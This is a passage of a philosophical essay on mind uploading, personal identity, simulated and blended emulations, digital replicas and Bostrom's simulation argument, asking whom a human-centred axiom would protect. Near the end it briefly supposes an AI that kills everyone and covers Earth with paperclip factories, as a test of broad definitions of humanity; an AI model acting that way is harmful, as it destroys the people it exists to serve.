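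A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain scanned in this detail was a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. The fly researchers' next targets are two small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

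Progress has been quick, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a newer estimate of about five years and $100 million, and its writer thinks today's readers may well live to see a human brain running on a computer.

Computers can already run far more simulated neurons than anyone has mapped. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders drew on databases about mouse brains in general rather than a scan of one mouse. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a German team showed a network could match the human cortex in size,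 with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. That network is not a copy of any particular person's cortex. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, said researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

Models of a particular animal's whole brain are much smaller. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a home computer running a model of all 166,700 of the male fly's neurons, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. The map of these neurons is the largest complete one, so nobody can yet build a larger model of this kind.

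Early in 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and released a video of it walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. The fly is not an upload in the sense that matters here. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, that separately trained controllers produce the walking, and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Two weeks after the announcement, a team under the biologist Bing Wen Brunton showed that a network based on a worm's nervous system, with some 300 neurons, could also learn to make a virtual fly's body walk. A virtual fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. Eon's head of engineering told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say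 the company's fly was not a full copy.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map shows how many connections there are between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how quickly it acts, so the simplest fly models use the same settings for every neuron. An upload of a person would need these details, because much of what she remembers probably depends on them.

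### Three questions about one upload

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman named Ruth, destroying it in the process, and then start an upload, which asks where her husband is. Whether the upload is Ruth, whether it is human and whether it has moral status are separate questions, though people tend to treat the answer to the first as if it settled the others.

The upload could be Ruth without being human. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson describes the person whom uploaders hope to create as "psychologically human, but not biologically". This appeals to transhumanists, who want technology to free people from the limits of the human body. They hope to stop being human and carry on existing. That isn't contradictory, because being human might be a stage in a person's existence, like being a child.

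The upload could also be human without being Ruth. Identical twins are both human, but they are different people. If "human" refers to a kind of mind, Ruth's upload has that kind of mind whether or not she survived the scan.

Whether a mind matters morally is a separate question from whether it is the same person or a human. The blended emulation continues nobody's life and has no human body. Yet if it can suffer, tormenting it for fun is wrong, just as tormenting a dog is. Suppose instead that Ruth's upload has her memories and habits but feels nothing. Someone who thinks memory and character are enough to make her the same person could say she has survived, and someone who defines "human" by how a mind is organised could call the upload human. Both could still deny that it matters for its own sake, on the grounds that nothing can go well or badly for it. Chalmers says that surviving like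 this would at best be a "zombified existence".

### Ruth as an animal

Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. If it is true, Ruth was once an embryo with no thoughts at all, and she would still exist if an injury left her body breathing but permanently unconscious. Its defenders usually rely on the thinking-animal argument:

1. There is a human animal sitting in Ruth's chair.
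2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ruth is the only thing in the chair that is thinking.
4. Therefore Ruth is that animal.

Few people would deny that the animal exists. Denying that it thinks is also awkward, because it has a healthy human brain and we accept that dogs think with much less. Someone who rejects the third premise has to accept that two thinkers are sitting in one chair, each convinced that she is Ruth, and that Ruth could never find out which one she is.

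The best-known reply compares Ruth to a clay statue. The statue and the lump of clay are made of the same matter, but squashing the clay destroys only the statue. Perhaps Ruth and the animal likewise share their matter and their thoughts, so it is a mistake to count them as two rival thinkers. Critics also point out that a similar argument seems to show that Ruth is her brain, which is in the chair and apparently thinking too. An animalist can answer that the brain doesn't think; the animal thinks using its brain, just as it walks using its legs.

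Olson argues that if Ruth is an animal, she will never be in a computer. He uses "central dogma" for the transhumanist belief that technology could literally move a person from a human body to a computer. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person, and asks only whether that person could be one of us. He argues that a material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as our bodies do, but not all at once. For example, nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. Uploading transfers only information, so the animal stays on the table, alive or dead. The same is true of Ruth if she is a brain.

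Transhumanists often reply that a person is a pattern. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. Olson objects that patterns don't change. When someone moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs change arrangement, but the square arrangement itself does not become circular. Ruth changes when she falls asleep or wakes up, so she is at most a thing that has a pattern, as stones and dogs do. This defeats the claim that a person is literally a pattern, but perhaps not the idea behind it. A transhumanist could say that Ruth is a process, like a game of chess that two people begin on a wooden board and finish by post.

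### Following the mind

Cerebrum transplants are a problem for animalism. Suppose surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain on which memory and thought depend, into another woman's empty skull. The patient who wakes up remembers Ruth's wedding and asks for Ruth's husband. Most people would say she is Ruth in a new body. But an animal can lose its cerebrum and stay alive, much as it can lose a kidney, so an animalist has to say that Ruth is still in her original body, alive but unconscious, and that somebody else has woken up with her memories.

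On the psychological view, Ruth continues to exist where her mental life continues. The philosopher Derek Parfit worked out the details in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An earlier and a later person have direct psychological connections if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did or carries out what she intended. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold from one day to the next in almost anyone's life. Ruth at eighty may have too few direct connections to Ruth at eight, so Parfit defines psychological continuity by overlapping chains of strong connections, which link her day by day to the child she was.

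In Parfit's most famous example, the teletransporter, a scanner on Earth destroys a man's body while recording the state of every cell. It radios the information to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and feels as if a moment has passed. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, the man has travelled to Mars, and by the same reasoning Ruth could travel into a computer.

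But not all versions of the psychological view go that far. Parfit distinguished them by what has to cause the psychological continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which is the continued existence of the brain, while wider versions allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. A cerebrum transplant satisfies the narrow version because the organ itself survives, but uploading doesn't because it transfers only data. Someone can therefore be convinced by the transplant case and still think that uploading would kill Ruth.

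Philosophers disagree along roughly these lines. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent towards a biological one. When asked about the teletransporter, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent chose death. Even among supporters of a psychological view, 22 per cent chose death.

### Two uploads of one woman

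If technicians can start one upload from Ruth's scan, they can start two. Suppose they destroy her brain and run the scan on two machines, creating uploads A and B. Each has the same claim to be Ruth. But if Ruth is A and Ruth is B, then A is B, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. A and B are plainly different people, since A might be telling a joke while B is asleep. So identity cannot simply consist in psychological continuity, because one person can be psychologically continuous with two later people but identical to at most one of them.

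Defenders of the psychological view have proposed several repairs. One adds a condition, that Ruth survives only if her mental life doesn't branch. On the closest-continuer view, she is whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided there is no tie. On a third view, a person is a sequence of stages spread out over time, and two people can share their early stages, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. These views and animalism give different verdicts:

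| View | One upload, brain destroyed | One upload, brain unharmed | Two uploads, brain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Ruth dies | Ruth stays in her body | Ruth dies |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Ruth is the upload | Ruth ceases to exist | Ruth ceases to exist |
| Closest continuer | Ruth is the upload | Ruth stays in her body | Ruth ceases to exist |
| Psychologically linked stages | Ruth is the upload | Two people shared Ruth's body all along | Two people shared Ruth's body all along |

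The rule against branching has an absurd result when the scan does no damage. Olson points out that Martians could be secretly copying your brain now, in which case you would cease to exist and somebody else would have your body and memories. The closest-continuer view avoids this, but it makes Ruth's survival on machine A depend on whether a technician next door switches on machine B. On the stage view, the number of people in Ruth's kitchen on Monday depends on what a clinic does on Friday.

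Parfit concluded instead that identity is not what matters in survival. His example was a man whose brain halves are transplanted into two bodies, but the argument applies equally to uploads. Suppose that if A alone were running, Ruth would have in A everything worth wanting from survival. Whether she has this should depend on how she is related to A, not on whether B is also running. So when both are running, she has what matters twice over, even though she is identical to neither. What matters must therefore be psychological continuity and connectedness, which Parfit called relation R, and identity matters only because it normally comes with them.

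Parfit's reply also addresses Olson's puzzle about copies and originals. An Austrian society wants to use a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain to bring him back to life, while a British society, which thinks he has suffered enough, wants only a replica to question. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. Olson takes this as a reason to doubt that uploading could move a person into a computer, since an original and a copy are surely different. Parfit could say that the societies disagree only about what to call the result.

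Olson disputes the first step, that a lone upload would give Ruth what she wants from survival. He imagines kidnappers who will copy her brain without harming it, then torture either her or the upload, and who let her choose which. If uploading preserved what matters in survival, a completely selfish Ruth should be indifferent. In her place, Olson would much rather the upload suffered, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish he wouldn't care about the upload at all.

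Olson's preference for sparing his own body is easy to share, but it doesn't show much. Someone can want her upload to be spared and want even more to be spared herself, if her body adds something to the relation. Olson's argument needs the stronger claim that she would care no more about her upload than about a stranger. People's reactions to that claim differ, and Olson says he is not very confident about it.

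### Whether an upload would feel anything

Olson granted that a computer could support a conscious person, but many people don't. Biological theorists hold that only living things, or systems with the brain's particular biology, can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other, so silicon organised in the same way as neurons could support it equally well. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. Nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, so without a principled difference between them, he thinks we should assume that both can. But the two cases aren't quite equivalent, because each of us knows of at least one conscious brain, while nobody knows of a conscious chip.

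Chalmers's main argument uses gradual replacement. Suppose each part in the man's replaced brain has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the neuron before it, so he behaves just as he would have otherwise. If he ends up without consciousness, it must have either vanished at one step or faded over many. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, took him from full experience to none, which seems extremely unlikely. If it faded, there was a time when, for example, he saw only in black and white but sincerely described the red of a sunset. He would have been reasoning perfectly well while being wrong about nearly everything in his own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He concludes that consciousness stays throughout, and that an upload with the same organisation would therefore also be conscious.

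Chalmers accepts that many properties don't carry over to a simulation, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on organisation. Biological theorists think consciousness is more like wetness. John Searle, whose Chinese Room Hoel used as a model for unfeeling machines, compared thinking with digestion and said that a perfect computer model of a stomach will not digest a pizza. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. An organism has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and energy within narrow limits or die, and feelings may originate in the brain's regulation of these. A program has no body chemistry to regulate, although a sufficiently detailed emulation would model it.

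Biological theorists also have an answer to the replacement argument. The man's reports come from his organisation, which by stipulation stays the same, so he would say that all was well whatever had happened to his experience, and his saying so is no evidence that it is unchanged. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. A functionalist can reply that these patients have brain damage that affects their judgement, while the man reasons as well as ever. Searle imagined instead that the man might notice his sight going and hear his own voice, outside his control, saying that he could see perfectly. But it is hard to say what he would notice this with, since every part of his brain would be doing just what it did before.

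The replacement argument is weakest at its last step, from a brain full of chips to a program. Chalmers treats silicon circuits in the skull and processes on a distant computer as interchangeable. On integrated information theory, which Hoel once worked on, they are very different, because consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware. Artificial neurons wired together like real ones could have the right structure, while an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of them would not. On that theory, the man with the replaced brain might be fully conscious and Ruth's upload might not be conscious at all. Chalmers is probably right that people would come to accept partly uploaded friends and relatives as conscious, but they could be mistaken.

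### Uploading a little at a time

Even a conscious upload of Ruth might not be Ruth. Chalmers uses the example of a molecule-for-molecule twin to show that having the same organisation as someone isn't enough to be that person. If someone killed Ruth but spared her twin, Ruth would still be dead.

He gives one argument that a person would not survive an instant, destructive upload, and one that they would. The first starts with a scan that leaves Ruth unharmed. She and the upload could then talk to each other, and it is natural to say that she is Ruth and the upload is a copy, with no claim to her house or her friends. If the upload isn't Ruth while she is standing beside it, it is hard to see how her death could make it Ruth.

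In the favourable argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Ruth's brain each month for 100 months. It seems that she survives each operation and therefore all of them. This argument has the same form as the one about the thousand operations and is open to the same replies, for instance that survival comes in degrees. Chalmers adds that if Ruth stays awake and a single stream of consciousness runs through the whole process, it is hard to believe that she died along the way. The surgeons could then work faster, taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If she survives at every speed, it would be odd if she died when the replacement was instantaneous.

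The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is wrong. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first as Parfit would, by allowing that Ruth survives in both the body and the upload without being identical to both. A pessimist should answer the second by saying that she survives because of the intermediate stages. Similarly, people often think that a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but that an identical ship built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would still hesitate before a destructive upload and considers the gradual route the safest.

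Olson doubts that anyone believes gradual uploading could work but instant uploading could not, because the difference would need an explanation. His own principle seems to provide one, since it allows a material thing to exchange all its matter slowly but not all at once. An animalist has a better reason to reject even gradual uploading. If the devices in Ruth's head pass more and more of her thinking by radio to a computer, a living woman remains at the other end of the link. She is the animal, so she is Ruth, and when her body dies Ruth dies, even if the computer goes on talking. By the same reasoning, the man with the replaced brain has survived, because his body is alive and the electronics in his skull are a prosthesis. Some animalists would make an exception if the surgeons also replaced his brainstem, which controls breathing and helps to control the heartbeat.

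### What it costs to count uploads in or out

Someone who holds a human-centred axiom can exclude uploads by defining "human" biologically. An upload is not an organism, cannot have children with anyone, and lacks almost every bodily trait in the human cluster. This exclusion is consistent and leaves few borderline cases apart from people partway through a gradual upload.

What Ruth loses if the upload is excluded depends on what else the holder of the axiom believes. If animalism is true, she loses nothing, because she died on the table and the upload is a new individual that never had her standing. If a wide psychological view is true, the upload is Ruth, and she has lost her special importance through a change she might be unable to detect from the inside. On the priority form of the axiom, her pain now counts for less than that of a stranger in the next ward, although it may still count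 for a good deal. The holder must also treat the upload differently from the man with the replaced brain, even if the same chips run their thoughts, because he has a living body and the upload doesn't.

Including uploads means giving up the biological definition, and there are two ways to replace it. One is to say that the upload is human because it continues the life of Ruth, who was human. This also requires the principle that once someone is human she always is, which a transhumanist who hopes to leave humanity behind would reject. Copying is another difficulty for this approach. If the upload must be identical to Ruth, then on most of the psychological views it could stop counting as human because somebody started a second one. Parfit's relation R avoids this problem, since both uploads can have it with Ruth, but R weakens over time, and an upload that had rewritten itself for ten thousand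 years might have almost no connection left to her. The blended emulation would be excluded from the start, however human its mind, because it continues nobody in particular.

Alternatively, the holder might say that the upload is human because it has a human kind of mind. Then nobody has to decide whether Ruth survived, and the second upload and the blended emulation both count as human. But a technician could then duplicate a human. However many votes they should have, a million copies of Ruth would have a million humans' claim to priority, and a single copy running after everyone else had died would satisfy the demand that there must always be humans.

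On either definition, an upload that felt nothing could still count as human unless the holder also required consciousness, and no existing instrument can check whether an upload is conscious. As with the man in the thousand operations, counting an upload as human is safer when a machine has orders to protect humans than under the continuity form of the axiom. If everybody uploaded and the biological theorists were right, no one would be left to notice the mistake. Someone who wants the future to stay human could therefore accept some uploads as human and still object to everyone becoming one.

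## Simulated humans, and the possibility that we are simulated

Ruth's upload began with a woman who had a body, a husband and a birth certificate. Other minds in computers might not come from any such person, yet be so like us that they never doubt they are human. Some philosophers think we may be such minds. If we are, an axiom that protects only flesh and blood would not protect us.

### Mina and Emma

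Suppose engineers simulate a town, including its weather, food and inhabitants, whose bodies and brains are modelled down to individual synapses. They design the first families from general knowledge of human biology, without scanning anyone, and let the town run for a few generations. Mina, a girl who grows up there, is a simulated human in the strict sense. She has parents, inherits a mixture of their genes and often catches colds, and her brain and body are organised in the same way as ours. But her cells are patterns in a computer's memory, and she has no ancestors or relatives outside it.

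People might also use the phrase for a blended emulation. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine one called Emma, built by a company in 2080. The company scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to the averages across them. At first her processing is so incoherent that Bradley and Saad hesitate to credit her with beliefs or desires. The engineers adjust her by trial and error for the computational equivalent of several million years, after which she resembles somebody dreaming or psychotic. After another million or so, she thinks clearly and has an ordinary person's background knowledge and at least an ordinary adult's mental abilities.

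Emma probably remembers very little of the volunteers' lives. If Ruth had volunteered, her memory of her wedding would depend on particular connections in her brain, and other people's brains would use the corresponding connections for other things. Averaging the brains would lose that memory and keep mainly what they all had in common.

Biological definitions of "human" exclude Emma for the same reasons they exclude Ruth's upload, although if being scanned makes someone a sort of parent, Emma has thousands of human parents. She also doesn't continue a human life. If 4,000 volunteers contributed equally, each supplied 0.025% of her, far too little for what Parfit called strong connectedness.

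If being human means having a human kind of mind, Emma is human, but it is harder to say when she became human. If a human kind of mind is one that works roughly as a healthy adult's does, she became human late in her training. But that definition excludes a man in a permanent delirium, so it fails the test of membership. If it is any mind with the general layout of a human brain, the delirious man is included, but Emma was human from her first day, before she could believe anything. The definition based on layout is better, since newborn babies don't believe much either. But it means that someone can be human without any of the thoughts or feelings that people usually have in mind when they praise humanity.

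Bradley and Saad warn that Emma's history is so unlike ours that we may be unable to imagine some of her experiences or the harms she could suffer. They still think deceiving her, or making her suffer for other people's benefit, would wrong her much as it would wrong one of us. Someone who holds the priority form of the axiom can agree that she has moral status but deny that she has a human's. But as with the woman a machine assembled from atoms, it is hard to point to anything in Emma's own life that would justify the difference.

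### Why a digital duplicate falls short

Mina and Emma are imaginary, but digital duplicates, AI models trained to imitate a particular person, already exist. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes several. After her best friend died in an accident, Eugenia Kuyda fed their saved conversations into an AI system to make a chatbot version of him, and later founded the chatbot company Replika. A research team that included Strasser trained GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Even experts found it difficult to tell Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from those of the model, which the team called DigiDan, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. The team deleted DigiDan after Dennett's death, as they had agreed with him.

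Another of Karpus and Strasser's examples suggests that writing like a human, as DigiDan did fairly well, isn't enough to be one. A group of artists in Berlin obtained five years of one woman's Google searches, reconstructed her life from them, and had an actress re-enact it on film. The woman found much of the result strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt at the time. She eventually broke off a meeting with the actress because her own memories were getting mixed up with the performance. The actress had reproduced a good deal of the woman's life, but she had used her own brain and methods to do it and hadn't acquired a second mind.

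GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a text, so DigiDan, like a model trained on somebody's diary, could reproduce the writing without the brain processes behind it. The difference would show if we changed Dennett's physical state instead of the question. If he had been drunk, his answers would have changed because alcohol acts on neurons. A simulation of his brain would include those neurons, so it could also simulate alcohol's effect on them. DigiDan contained no simulation of those neurons, so it could at best have imitated the way drunk philosophers write.

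Researchers who work on the ethics of duplicates describe them with similar caution. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) work towards an international consensus on how people should use them. They say duplicates can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, depending on how developers train them, and recommend treating them as tools for particular settings. Karpus and Strasser are more generous, arguing that the connections Parfit cared about come in degrees, so a replica might in some circumstances be an extension of a person without being that person. Dennett himself suggested that such replicas were counterfeits. But even if Karpus and Strasser are right, an extension of a human, such as a diary or an artificial leg, need not be a human.

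Emma has the layout of a human brain, so a definition of "human" by kind of mind includes her, even though she has nobody's life story. The definition excludes DigiDan, which had many of Dennett's opinions but not that layout. DigiDan could conceivably have had some other kind of mind, but it would then have been a human-made intelligence that imitated Dennett well.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, gives a reason to think that we could be in Mina's situation. He imagines "posthuman" civilisations, with vastly better technology than ours, running "ancestor-simulations" of everyone who lived before them. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the workings of a human brain in enough detail, but not that behaving like a human would be enough. A world full of DigiDans therefore wouldn't help his argument.

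On Bostrom's figures, a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate every human life so far in at most 15 millionths of a second. He estimates that simulating one brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. For 100 billion people who each live 50 years, at 30 million seconds a year, that comes to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom gives totals more than ten times lower, apparently by mistake, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) He cites an estimate that such a computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating people's surroundings takes much less computation than simulating their brains, because the program can leave out microscopic detail until somebody looks through a microscope.

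Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *n* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If an average of *H* people live in a civilisation before that stage, then for every *H* people outside simulations there are *pqnH* inside them. The share of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is therefore

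*f* = *pqnH* / (*pqnH* + *H*) = *pqn* / (*pqn* + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million. Then *pqn* is 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, which is 10, and *f* is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With a billion simulations each, *f* rises to 99.99 per cent. For *f* to be 1 per cent with a million simulations each, *pq* would have to be about one in a hundred million.

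Since *n* could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost none of those that do run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He adds that if we knew that a fraction *f* of people with such experiences were simulated, and had no evidence about whether we were among them, each of us should assign a probability of *f* to living in a simulation. Likewise, if 30 per cent of people carried a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should think there was a 30 per cent chance that you carried it.

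Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) explain a flaw in the formula and try to repair it in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as those that don't. Suppose there are only two civilisations. A trillion people live in one before it dies out. A billion live in the other, which then becomes posthuman and simulates its past ten times. The formula puts the share of people who are simulated at 5/6, or 83 per cent, but only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people live in simulations, about 1 per cent. The argument still works if the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor. It also works if we count only people at our own point in history, such as those born around the invention of fast computer processors.

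In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers gives other reasons why the simulated share could stay low. Conscious simulations might be impossible, for instance, or simulators might avoid making them. Civilisations might also fill the unsimulated world with robots that have experiences like ours, and the formula leaves these robots out. Chalmers is still broadly sympathetic to the argument. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, reports that Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25 per cent and Bostrom at about 20. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not. He also rejects the common belief that running many simulations ourselves must raise the odds.

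Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that someone may know that most human-like beings are simulated and still be reasonably confident that she isn't. Her evidence may include more than her experiences. If it includes the fact that light is irritating her eyes, she cannot be simulated, because simulated people have at best simulated eyes. Chalmers replies that if you knew that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos were holograms, you should be 90 per cent confident that you were looking at a hologram, even if you were looking at a real zebra. That seems right, and it means that having real eyes would give us little reason to think we aren't simulated if we knew that most people like us lacked them, but we don't know that. Bostrom himself believes that we are probably not simulated, as he says in *The Simulation Argument* (2008), a reply to another critic.

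### An axiom that excludes its authors

A one-in-five chance is enough to cause problems for a human-centred axiom. Weatherson summarises Bostrom's conclusion as saying that we are "probably not humans". The philosopher Anthony Brueckner, the critic to whom Bostrom was replying, likewise contrasted humans with "conscious computer simulations of humans". If this natural way of talking is correct and we live in a simulation, then nobody we know of who has asserted the axiom is human, including Hoel and Jonas. The Shakespeare we read would not have been human either, and our future could not stay human because our past wasn't.

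There might not be humans anywhere else, either. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, quotes Bostrom's definition of posthumans as beings so far beyond us that they are "no longer unambiguously human". If such beings were simulating us, the only unambiguous humans might be the ancestors they modelled us on, who could have died a million years ago.

The holder of the axiom can avoid this by counting simulated people as human. But then someone can be human without a biological body or any place on the tree of life, so the holder loses the usual reason for excluding Mina and Ruth's upload. It seems that the axiom either might exclude the people who wrote it or can't define "human" by biology.

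Even if we probably don't live in a simulation, a definition of "human" that excludes simulated people leaves a substantial chance that the axiom protects none of the people it was meant for. It also misrepresents what people care about. If physicists proved tomorrow that our world is a simulation, a father who holds the axiom would conclude that humans are stranger than anyone supposed, and would still believe that his daughter had always mattered in the way he thought.

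### What the word would refer to

The father's reaction fits a well-known theory about how words get their meanings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water" they mean XYZ, because that is the liquid they have always dealt with, whereas we mean H₂O. "Human" might work in the same way and refer to whatever kind of being its users are. It would then refer to beings made of ordinary matter if that is what we are, and to beings made of computation if we live in a simulation. "We are human" would be true in both cases, so Weatherson's summary of Bostrom would be false even if we are simulated.

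This reply even lets the holder keep a biological definition. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation is right when she says she has hands, because her word refers to the things at the ends of her arms, which are patterns of bits in a computer. Similarly, if we live in a simulation, real hands are made of bits, and so are real cells, embryos and ancestors. On this view, we would have learned something surprising about what living things are made of, as people did when they learned that solid tables are mostly empty space. A requirement that humans be biological organisms would still include us.

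Putnam and Chalmers reach this conclusion by different routes. Putnam relied on the principle that a word can refer to a thing only if its users have the right sort of causal connection with it. *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as only a necessary condition for reference. Chalmers thinks the principle proves too little, because chemists who talked about phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off, had plenty of causal connections with burning, yet phlogiston didn't exist. In *Précis of Reality+*, he argues instead from the roles things play. Photons are whatever plays the photon's role in physics, and if we live in a simulation, something digital plays that role, so photons are digital.

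*The Virtual isn't Real* (Champagne, 2024) disputes Chalmers's claim that simulated things are real, and points out that he relies on an ideal case, a simulation that is both perfect and permanent. The axiom needs a weaker claim than Chalmers's. It only needs "human" to refer to the people who use the word, and they exist even if the simulated objects around them don't.

### Would people we simulate be human?

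The reply from reference guarantees that we are human by tying the word "human" to us. So if we don't live in a simulation, Mina isn't human in our sense. Chalmers likewise says that, in that case, virtual hands are not hands. Yet Mina is right when she says "I am human", because she uses the word to refer to her own kind. She and the engineer who built her town could both assert the axiom in identical words, and each would leave the other out. They wouldn't contradict each other, just as two mothers don't when each says "my children come first".

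The result is stranger if Ruth's upload moves in next door to Mina, with a virtual body like everyone else's in the town. According to Chalmers, a person who has only recently entered a simulation still uses words for things outside it. If he seems to be in Las Vegas and believes he is, he is wrong, because by "Las Vegas" he means the city outside the simulation. By the same reasoning, Ruth's upload would use "human" for organisms outside the computer, at least at first. If she said that neither she nor Mina was human, and Mina said that they both were, both would be right, because they would mean different things by the word. A machine ordered to protect humans would have to know which meaning its orders used.

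The answer changes if we live in a simulation. Brueckner claimed that a simulated person couldn't create further conscious minds, because she would only seem to build a computer. Bostrom answers that one program can run another, which can run a third, and that the hardware at the bottom really carries out every computation. Our minds and Mina's would then run on the same physical machine. Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, points out that a word for a kind also applies to members its users have never encountered, so gold on an undiscovered planet is still gold. If we turned out to be a kind of being that consists of computation, Mina might well belong to the same kind. Whether she is human would then depend on whether we are simulated, and nobody could find that out by examining her.

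All this assumes that "human" works like "water", and it may not. Chalmers thinks that words such as "friend" and "philosopher" keep their meaning from one level to the next. Mina's friends are friends in our sense, although they live in her world. Hanley suggests that words whose reference changes between levels name structures, and that the others name functions. People use "human" in both ways. A vet who says that a drug is unsafe for humans means a kind of body. When Hoel hopes that the future will be human, he mostly means a way of living. If "human" in the axiom has Hoel's meaning, Mina is human in our sense, whatever she or we are made of.

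### Drawing the line at our own level

Someone who wants to exclude Mina could explicitly define humans as the human-like people on our own level of reality. This has some merit, because people on the same level can marry, inherit from each other and go to war, and many special duties arise from such relationships. But engineers could give Mina a camera and a robot arm in our world, or just a telephone line. She could then have a job here and pay taxes, and it would be much less obvious that her level should count against her.

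Our simulators, if we have any, could also use the rule to justify treating us as we treat Mina. They could say that people on their level come first. Our only objection would be the same as Mina's objection to us, that they had drawn the line in the wrong place.

Someone who holds the axiom might reply that we at least know we are not the people we create. Chalmers accepts this for simulated people whose experiences differ noticeably from ours, but exact copies are a harder case. Suppose an engineer presses a button that creates ten simulated copies of her, and each copy seems to remember pressing it. On Bostrom's reasoning, each of the eleven women should put the odds that she is a copy at ten to one, although Chalmers notes that many philosophers think the original has reason to believe she is the original. If Bostrom is right, each woman, including the original, should think that a rule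 putting unsimulated people first would probably disadvantage her.

Defining "human" by type of experience avoids the question of levels. In Chalmers's version of the simulation argument, a "humanlike" being is roughly one with the same sorts of conscious experiences as ours. He also argues that simulated beings can matter morally in roughly the way humans do, provided they are conscious. If "human" meant humanlike in this sense, it would cover us whatever we are made of, as well as Mina and all eleven engineers. Emma would be a borderline case if her experiences were as strange as Bradley and Saad suspect. A robot that had never been part of a simulation would also count as human if its experiences were enough like ours. Some holders of the axiom would welcome that, but those who hoped to keep the world for people with human parents would need another definition.

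## Wide definitions: whether humanity includes its descendants and its creations

Philosophers who write about the far future often define humanity without reference to species. They want the word to still apply in a million years, when evolution or engineering may have left no members of *Homo sapiens*. But a definition broad enough to include those descendants could also include a machine that kills us.

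### Intelligent life from Earth

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed "our extinction" separately from threats to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". By 2013 he was defining humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. He explained that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer have children with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe.

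This covers the gene-edited descendant, Ruth's upload and Mina, but also some less welcome candidates. If people died out and the descendants of raccoons built cities thirty million years later, they would be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a species which evolved to fill our place would not strictly be part of humanity's future, but his later phrase does not exclude it. An AI that killed everyone and covered the planet with paperclip factories would also be an intelligence from Earth. One could deny that the AI was alive, but any standard that excluded it might also exclude Ruth's upload.

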